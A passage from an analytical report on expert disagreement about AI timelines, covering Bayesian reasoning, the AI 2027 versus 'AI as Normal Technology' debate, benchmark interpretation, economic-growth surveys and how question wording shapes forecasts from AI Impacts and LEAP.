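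Blank answers can have the opposite effect on the apparent spread. If the least certain experts skip a question, the remaining answers come from people more willing to take a position, and the panel may look more divided than the whole group of experts is. A survey could measure both effects with Bruine de Bruin and Carman's follow-up question, which asked people whether their number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. If the spread stayed the same after removing everyone who said they didn't know, the experts' disagreement would be about AI itself.

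## Different accounts of how AI progress works

Experts may also disagree about what makes AI systems better, whether better systems speed up the research that produces the next ones, and what else has to change before they transform ordinary work. Two people who start out equally confident can end up with different confidence levels after seeing the same new result, because these beliefs determine how much weight each person gives it.

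Gita and Hugo, for example, both give a 20% chance that AI will be doing most desk work by 2035. Three new models then appear, each able to complete longer programming jobs than the one before. Gita thinks AI that programs well will soon help to improve itself, so she gives each model a likelihood ratio of 3. Hugo accepts the results, but he thinks the date depends on how quickly companies reorganise, which programming tests don't measure, so he gives each model a likelihood ratio of 1. After the third model, Gita's estimate has risen to 87%, while Hugo's is still 20%.

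Clara and Dan had different priors but gave the evidence the same weight, so the ratio between their odds stayed the same. Gita and Hugo began with the same prior and were equally willing to give a number, but the ratio of Gita's odds to Hugo's grew from 1 to 27.

Some real disputes look like Gita and Hugo's. Sarma and colleagues observe that people on both sides of the argument over AGI expect test scores to keep rising, but disagree about whether the improvement will carry over to tasks that are new to the systems. Two other studies asked experts to assume that capable AI had arrived and to forecast what would happen next. The experts still had large disagreements, which suggests that they differ about more than when it will arrive.

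### Research that speeds itself up

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*. The scenario describes how AGI could arrive by 2027 and how AI could soon afterwards far exceed human ability, mainly by automating AI research.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Companies use AI to write code and run experiments, which gives them better AI sooner, and the better AI then does more of the research. The loop doesn't need a sudden jump. The group compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the next.

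The group's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" such a system needs. Effective compute combines computing power and the efficiency of algorithms in one figure. If a new AI system uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

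In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group shortened its timelines slightly again and said it was somewhat more confident in them because it had better evidence and a better model.

Slow adoption in the wider economy matters little on this account, because the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, and their staff are already expert users. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that superintelligent AI could then help remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut bureaucracy. Its members expect more difficulty in industries that would have to build robots and refit factories.

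They also reject the idea that AI must learn slowly from the real world. Self-driving cars took about two decades to develop, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. The group concludes that the cars took so long because AI has learned inefficiently from data, and that this efficiency could improve. Teenagers show that faster learning is possible, but they start with sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving around, and their example doesn't show how soon AI companies will find a comparable method.

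### Limits outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to have profound effects, but on a timescale more like electricity's. The core of their view is that a long chain of causes connects an AI system's abilities to its effects on society (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*).

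Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the four stages of the chain. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters learn to use the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt more deeply, which can require new rules or the agreement of many parties. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and faster research removes only the limit on the first.

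Some learning can happen only after people start using a system. Epic, a medical software company, tested a tool for detecting sepsis and found it highly accurate, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Self-driving cars needed repeated rounds of improvement, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. Safety limited how quickly each round could expand. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero could learn in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms no one.

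The need for reliability also slows adoption. If a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and can't notice or fix its errors, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. An impressive demonstration can therefore come well before a product that a bank or hospital would let run unsupervised.

Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed self-improvement in their original essay, which surprised Alexander, who considers it central. Their reason is that AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. For the same reason, they thought it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 drew people to their view, and they don't think a breakthrough should drive people away from it. Their response to such news is close to Hugo's likelihood ratio of 1, but not exactly 1, because they admit that their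 whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The two teams agree in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. But they read even present-day evidence differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably covered different people or counted different uses, and neither figure measures how often AI changed a doctor's decision.

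Much of the dispute is about how far AI companies can advance on their own. If they can get nearly everything they need from computers and their own staff, slow adoption by customers won't hold them back, but if better AI requires years of feedback from hospitals, factories and offices, they can't advance much faster than those customers adopt it.

### What benchmark scores measure

Many of these arguments centre on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to AI systems. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a familiar exchange in which a policy researcher calls benchmarks broken and a machine-learning researcher replies that they have guided a decade of progress. He thinks both are right, because they mean different uses of the same score. Researchers can use a score to find out which of two methods works better, even if it doesn't show that a system is ready for a clinic.

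People also interpret METR's time-horizon chart differently. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) describes people who extend the line and expect AI to do month-long tasks by 2030. Others see isolated software and reasoning problems that AI solves only half the time, and conclude that the chart shows little about ordinary work.

Two forecasters could agree on every future benchmark score and still have different timelines. Suppose both give a 90% chance that AI will master a hard set of office tests by 2029. One thinks a system that masters them has a 60% chance of being able to take over most remote jobs within two years, and the other thinks 10%. Counting only this route, the first gives a 54% chance that AI will be able to take over most remote jobs by 2031, and the second gives 9%.

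Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, as a real example. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when he commented on the difference, while Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades. Crucially, they disagree about how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. In general, though, forecasters who expected AGI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores.

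No benchmark measures the ability to take over remote jobs, so Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, extrapolates from the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and other large technology firms. He estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and takes revenue of that size as a sign that AI has automated that work. Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but would take centuries if it kept growing by the same dollar amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023.

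Erdil expected something in between. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but growth then slowed about tenfold. In April 2025 he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could fully automate remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil also argues that success on narrow tests is a misleading guide to how cheap AI workers will be. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research projects. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. He expects AI to lose more of its advantage as it takes on tasks that human brains are better suited to.

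Erdil's account also differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's. He thinks AI could eventually make the economy grow explosively, but only after it has automated much of ordinary work and people have reinvested the gains in more chips, data and factories. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* lists a related disagreement about whether change will come mainly from superhuman researchers or from the automation of everyday tasks. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in AI algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power.

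### Why new data may not settle the matter

In July 2025 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, held a workshop on automating AI research for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that people with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Participants broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion" was possible but disagreed about how likely it was.

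The participants often talked past each other because they had different models of research in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over a growing share of research and multiplies researchers' productivity, first by a little, then tenfold, a hundredfold and more.
- **Fizzle:** AI still takes over a growing share, but the extra research yields too little to keep the process going, and abilities level off.
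- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some parts of research, and the parts it can't do limit the total.
- **Expanding pie:** AI takes over old tasks, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

An explosion and a fizzle are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose a first round of automated research improves AI by 10 points on some scale. If each round's gain is 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains keep growing until something else stops them. If each gain is 0.8 times as large as the last, the total can never exceed 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points. Yet after three rounds the totals are about 36 points in the first case and 24 in the second, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

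Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

If AI automates a fraction *p* of the work, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the AI is. Automating half of the work can at most double the speed, and a tenfold increase requires automating at least 90%. So Cotra's judgement that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic fits all four models. A tenfold increase would be much harder to reconcile with persistent bottlenecks.

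Both groups at the workshop could also explain away results that didn't fit their expectations. At the time, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could call this evidence of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI automates more tasks, the person expecting slow progress can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, and that the next ones may not be.

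Even clear figures from inside a company could be read both ways. Suppose staff at a leading AI company give its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The company reports that the agents completed 25% of such tasks without help in April and 50% in October. The October rate was 80% for tasks that involve monitoring experiments, but only 25% for those that involve fixing complicated code.

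Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's account would probably point out that the success rate doubled in six months at one of the few companies that matter most for the loop. On that view, the weak result on complicated code shows where the next gains will come from. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account could reply that the agents still failed half the time, on tasks staff had chosen to give them. Neither the length of these tasks nor the success rate would show whether AI can choose a research direction, or whether a hospital can use the result.

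A success rate stuck at 25% would be evidence against a rapid loop. But a rise to 50% would be about equally likely under both accounts, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take on more research over time. Even a large amount of such data therefore wouldn't bring supporters of the two accounts into agreement.

Toner and colleagues recommend collecting more evidence from inside AI companies, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. If researchers keep discovering new tasks that only they can do, the expanding-pie model becomes more plausible. But clear evidence of an explosion in AI progress could come late, because the hardest work, such as setting research priorities, may show little sign of automation until shortly before AI can do all of it.

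### Forecasts that assume AI matches top researchers

A different approach is to ask people what they would expect if they saw a particular result. METR tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, in a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

The main question was whether AI progress would speed up threefold. The researchers defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grew by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They also asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and world energy use doubling or halving within a year.

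| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of the four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about acceleration disappeared when they assumed that AI could do month-long research. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. The experts may have changed their forecasts little because many of them already expected AI to reach that level. Assuming human-level results on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, changed neither group's forecasts much, partly because many people already expected AI to achieve those results by 2027.

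Both groups thought extreme societal events would be more likely if AI progress sped up threefold or tenfold, but they still disagreed widely about how likely. Superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and to people's ability to intervene. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups were partly forecasting different scenarios. METR treats the results as suggestive because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

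### Growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about the American economy in a larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

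The researchers described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere human drivers can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, but it didn't have to be widely used.

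Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Participants then made economic forecasts, both overall and under each scenario. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
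|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth no faster than America's after the Second World War. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. In the same scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

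A single growth forecast combines a view about how fast AI will improve with a view about what it will do to the economy. Iris gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens. Jonas gives it only 20% but expects 8% growth. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Their overall forecasts are

Iris: 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.5%

Jonas: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%

Iris expects faster AI progress than Jonas but slower growth. They disagree about both progress and its effects, but the effects matter more to the gap between their growth forecasts. If Jonas adopted her 50% estimate for progress and kept his own view of the effects, his forecast would rise to 5%, and the gap would grow from 0.7 percentage points to 2.5. If he instead adopted her view of the effects and kept his own 20% estimate for progress, his forecast would be 2.2%, and the gap would shrink to 0.3 points.

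Karger and colleagues split the spread of the economists' forecasts into each person's own doubt and the disagreement between people, as in the analysis of LEAP's forecasts. They also separated doubt and disagreement about which scenario will occur from doubt and disagreement about the outcome within that scenario.

| Source of variance among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
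|---|---|---|---|
| Own doubt about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. For growth in 2030, about 98% of the variance from disagreement concerns how AI at a given level of ability would affect the economy, and about 2% concerns which level AI will reach.

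Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 essay, which Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Some well-known disputes fit his view. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which growth becomes explosive. Karger and colleagues accept that these economists agree on much of the theory but are thinking about AI systems with very different abilities.

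The two conclusions could both be right about different groups. The middle half of Karger's economists gave rapid progress a probability between about 7% and 20%, so there wasn't much disagreement about it. Suppose instead that one forecaster gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 90%, and both expect 10% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Their overall growth forecasts are 2.4% and 9.2%, and the whole gap comes from their disagreement about the pace of AI. A comparison of Acemoglu with the heads of AI companies might look more like this than like a survey of mostly academic economists.

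The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, but not enough to explain the result for 2030. People gave full ranges only for their overall forecasts and for the rapid scenario, so the researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who expects slow progress and another who expects moderate progress therefore seem to disagree about the effects of the same AI. The median growth forecasts were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate. Even if half of the economists had been certain of slow progress and half certain of moderate, this would have produced a variance of only 0.09, or 4% of the total of 2.23. The observed disagreement within scenarios was 16.1% of the total.

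The results for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who assume rapid progress until then may expect quite different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economic effects. People may also have pictured the same scenario differently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it was limited, since those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

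### Whether these accounts rest on priors

In a formal sense, a causal account is just another prior. Gita and Hugo have the same credence about desk work in 2035 but different credences about what drives progress, so they give the new models different weight. They are like the chess spectators who agreed that white was ahead but disagreed about who was playing white. Some accounts also rest on base rates. Economists who expect slow effects because electricity spread slowly are using a reference class, and Karger and colleagues describe the economists' reasons as priors about economics and institutions.

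Beliefs about AI's pace and beliefs about its effects seem to be largely separate, at least among participants in Karger's survey and members of LEAP. If a single prior, such as general optimism about AI, lay behind all of a person's answers, economists who thought rapid progress more likely should have forecast much higher growth. In Karger's survey they forecast only slightly higher growth, and their forecasts overlapped heavily with everyone else's. Members of LEAP answered some of the same questions in February 2026 and gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's participants had, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

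METR's pilot gives the reply more support. When METR asked people to assume faster progress, the two groups raised their probabilities of extreme events by similar proportions. This is closer to Clara and Dan than to Gita and Hugo, because the groups started far apart but gave the assumption similar weight. Different priors about how often societies go through extreme change would explain that pattern without disagreement about how AI works. The sample is too small to settle the question, but a larger survey could repeat the comparison.

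People can test separate beliefs about causes one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work, and they accept that reaching those thresholds will test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. If AI could do most of an insurance company's work as cheaply and reliably as its staff, and the company still took ten years to reorganise, Gita would have reason to lower her likelihood ratios. If the company and others like it reorganised within a year, Hugo would have to start giving weight to the programming tests.

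## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Surveys can create some of the disagreement they record, because people answer the same question differently when its wording changes. To measure this, researchers can divide people at random, give each group a different wording and compare the answers. The groups should have much the same priors, base rates and ideas about AI on average, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the wording.

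### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran a large experiment of this kind in October 2023. It invited people who had published at six top AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them took part, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The forecasts are now out of date, and AI Impacts has a report on a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose headline describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". The gaps between answers to different wordings are still informative, because similar gaps appeared in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys.

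One question was about when machines, working unaided, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the people who got this question saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote down how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half saw three time spans (10, 20 and 40 years) and wrote down the probability that machines would be able to do this by the end of each.

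Both formats should give the same forecast. Someone who sees an even chance of such machines within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given 50%, and "50%" when given 20 years. But people asked for years put the even chance 17 years away, in about 2040, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

Those figures come from combined curves, but the gap is just as clear in the raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% probability, the median answer was 20. When others were asked for the probability at 20 years, the median was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. The same gap appeared for single jobs. When researchers were asked for the year with an even chance that AI could replace retail salespeople, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.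 When others were asked for the probability that it could do so by 2043, the median was only 50%.

Nobody has established why this happens. People may take hints from the numbers in the question. Asking for the year when the probability reaches 90% suggests that it eventually will, and a person who doubts this has no obvious year to give. A list of dates that extends 40 years ahead may suggest that a long wait is normal. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

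The LEAP panel gave the years by which it thought AGI would be 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have arrived. In AI Impacts' survey, a similar format produced earlier dates than asking for the probability of arrival by given years. If the same effect holds for LEAP, the panel's median of 2050 would have been later under the second format.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asked a separate group when it would be possible to automate every occupation, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to consider only what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecast was an even chance by 2047 for tasks (1,714 answers) and by 2116 for occupations (774 answers), 69 years later.

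The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The probability of automating all occupations by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability of automating all tasks by then, but in the survey it was far lower. According to Adamczewski's figures, the combined forecast for occupations did not reach 20% until 2051, four years after the forecast for tasks reached 50%.

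AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had similar views. No researcher contradicted themselves, but many in either group would presumably have given very different answers to the other question.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know its cause. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if researchers were very pessimistic about the future. If there is a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 without a disruption, the overall chance of automating all occupations by then must be at least half the chance that no disruption occurs. For the overall chance to be below 20%, researchers would have to think that a major disruption to science before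 2047 was more than 60% likely.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. They had therefore just been thinking about the hardest case, whereas "every task" may not have brought any particular task to mind. Despite the instructions, some people may also have taken automating an occupation to mean that employers had replaced the workers. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read about jobs.

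One of Yarrow Bouchard's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people can reasonably deny that an occupation is just a set of tasks. A nurse's job, for example, might include responsibilities that nobody would put on a list of tasks. If so, the later date is less irrational, but the two headline figures describe different events, and a reader who has seen only one of them wouldn't know that.

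Most readers have probably seen only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the survey soon after it came out and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh also gave the later date for occupations.

### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date; no respondent gave it as an answer. Each person supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to them to estimate that person's probability for all the remaining years. They then averaged everyone's curves, and the average crossed 50% in 2047.

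The fit for some individuals was poor. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a curve that has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through three points. One person gave 90% for a date 150 years away, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points and found that the combined forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

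The method for combining the curves matters much more. The table shows five hypothetical experts and two ways of summarising their probabilities.

| Year | Ana | Bo | Cy | Dee | Eli | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 80% | 70% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 33% | 10% |
| 2055 | 95% | 90% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| 2070 | 99% | 97% | 50% | 40% | 14% | 60% | 50% |
| 2100 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 74% | 90% |

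From the same expert answers, a journalist would report 2055 using the mean and 2070 using the median. Ana and Bo's answers raise the mean in the early years, while Dee and Eli's keep it down by 2100. Adamczewski found the same pattern for all tasks, all occupations and each of the four single jobs. The pattern is extreme for occupations, where the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of researchers still give the event a low probability centuries from now.

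Other ways to combine forecasts work badly on this survey. Averaging the years fails because a few people wrote enormous numbers. Among researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000. Averaging on the scale of odds, as Clara and Dan could do to reach 13%, fails because a single forecaster at 0% or 100% pulls the whole group to the same extreme, and for nearly every year some of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

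Adamczewski prefers the median but says he has very low confidence that it is better than the mean. He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, because he sees them as two wordings of one question. His combined forecast is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the widely quoted one from the same survey. He recommends quoting at least two points on the curve instead of a single year.

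### Percentages and odds

Wording has a much larger effect on estimates of very small probabilities. In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20, when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of the odds of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) reports these figures and gives the ratio between the two medians as 750,000. Grace and colleagues describe a similar gap, nearly a millionfold, in college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI.

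The two versions differed in the form of the answer and in whether people saw examples, so comparing them can't show how much each change mattered. Either could have a large effect. People who answer with a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest possible answer, even if they think the event is far less likely than that. Examples give people a sense of what smaller probabilities mean, but a list of rare events may also suggest that extinction is similarly unlikely. The lower median is therefore not necessarily closer to what people believed, and many of them may have had no particular number in mind until someone asked.

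AI researchers might be harder to sway, because they are used to working with numbers. Grace and colleagues also doubt that more examples would radically lower the answers of participants who had thought more about AI risk, because these participants tended to give higher estimates. But people may have thought about the risk a lot because they already considered it high, so this is only weak reassurance.

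Smaller changes in wording affected researchers' answers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which lists three versions of a question about extinction, all answered with percentages.

| Event in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
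| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Describing how a disaster would happen may make it easier to imagine and so seem more probable. This twofold difference is still tiny compared with the 750,000-fold one.

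Wording can't distort the answers to most timeline questions as much as it did in the public experiment, because a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 can be multiplied by only about three before it reaches 100%. Wording matters most for estimates of extinction, where one expert may say 1% and another one in a million, and nobody can check either number against past cases.

### Shares of a panel reported as probabilities

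The published results of LEAP's first survey described the answers to a different question from the one the panel received. Murphy and colleagues gave panelists three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented these as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

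The share of people who will agree that something happened is different from the probability that it will happen. Suppose Kim and Lee are each asked what share of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Kim thinks rapid progress is 51% likely, and expects 95% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Kim might reasonably answer 95%, since that is the most likely result. Lee has the same expectations about the panel but thinks rapid progress is 49% likely, and so answers 5%. A reader who took these answers as probabilities would think Kim and Lee disagree widely, though their probabilities differ by only two percentage points.

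Kim could instead give the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If *c* is the credence in rapid progress, *a* is the share of panelists who will choose it if it happens and *b* is the share who will choose it anyway if it doesn't, the average is

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

For Kim, the weighted average is 0.51 × 95% + 0.49 × 5%, or about 51%. This average is also the best answer for someone scored on squared error. Kim's answer now matches Kim's credence, but only because 51% is so close to 50%. Forecasters who average this way can give the published figure of 23% while holding very different views.

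| Credence in rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 11% | 85% | 15% | 23% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 23% |
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |

The forecaster in the last row is sure that progress won't be rapid but expects nearly a quarter of the panel to say that it was. Nobody can infer the panelists' credences from their answers without knowing how each panelist expected the others to behave and whether they were thinking in averages.

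Some panelists probably ignored the wording and gave their own probability, in which case the original report would be right about them by accident. Others may have misread the question in a different way. One LEAP forecaster wrote in a comment under Bouchard's post that they had read it as asking for the chance that a scenario would get more of the panel's votes than either of the others. The forecaster saw this mistake as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

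Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design in the same discussion. The institute pays for accuracy, so it needs questions with checkable answers. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count votes. Murphy also said that other research had successfully used forecasts of a group's judgement, and that most of LEAP's many questions are about things that are easier to check. These are good reasons to include a question about votes, but the answers still aren't probabilities, and the institute could have asked for those too.

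Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs, and there was no option in which AI barely improved. She thought the slow scenario came close to AGI and could push people towards expecting fast progress. Murphy replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that panelists gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them evidently didn't find it too ambitious.

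Bouchard replied that Tereick could have dismissed the problem whatever the result. If 95% had gone to the slow scenario, he could have said that the wording hadn't misled panelists. She is right that a single version of a question can't show how much its wording affected people. To measure that, the institute would have to give a random part of the panel a second version with a stagnation scenario. Until it does, her claim that the scenarios biased the answers is also a guess.

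The institute accepted the point about probabilities. By early December 2025 it had changed both the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction affected one of the report's 18 questions, but that question was important because few of the others were about AI progress as a whole.

In its 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The institute can still resolve this question by counting votes. A person who thinks an event is 51% likely, and expects nearly everyone to notice it, should give a 51% chance that most of the panel will agree. The majority could still be wrong, but a small chance of that changes the answer only slightly. Someone with an 80% credence in AGI who thinks the majority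 has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether or not AGI exists, would answer 77%.

### Comparisons that survive

Surveys with different wording can't be compared safely. AI Impacts' even chance by 2047 and LEAP's median date of 2050 are for very different milestones. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP asked about AGI that can do nearly all non-physical tasks, even if it costs more than a person. When the chance of no AGI before 2100 is included, LEAP's panel gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. So LEAP's experts, answering two and a half years later, gave a lower probability to what should be an easier milestone. The surveys reached different kinds of people and combined their answers differently, so this doesn't show that experts became more sceptical.

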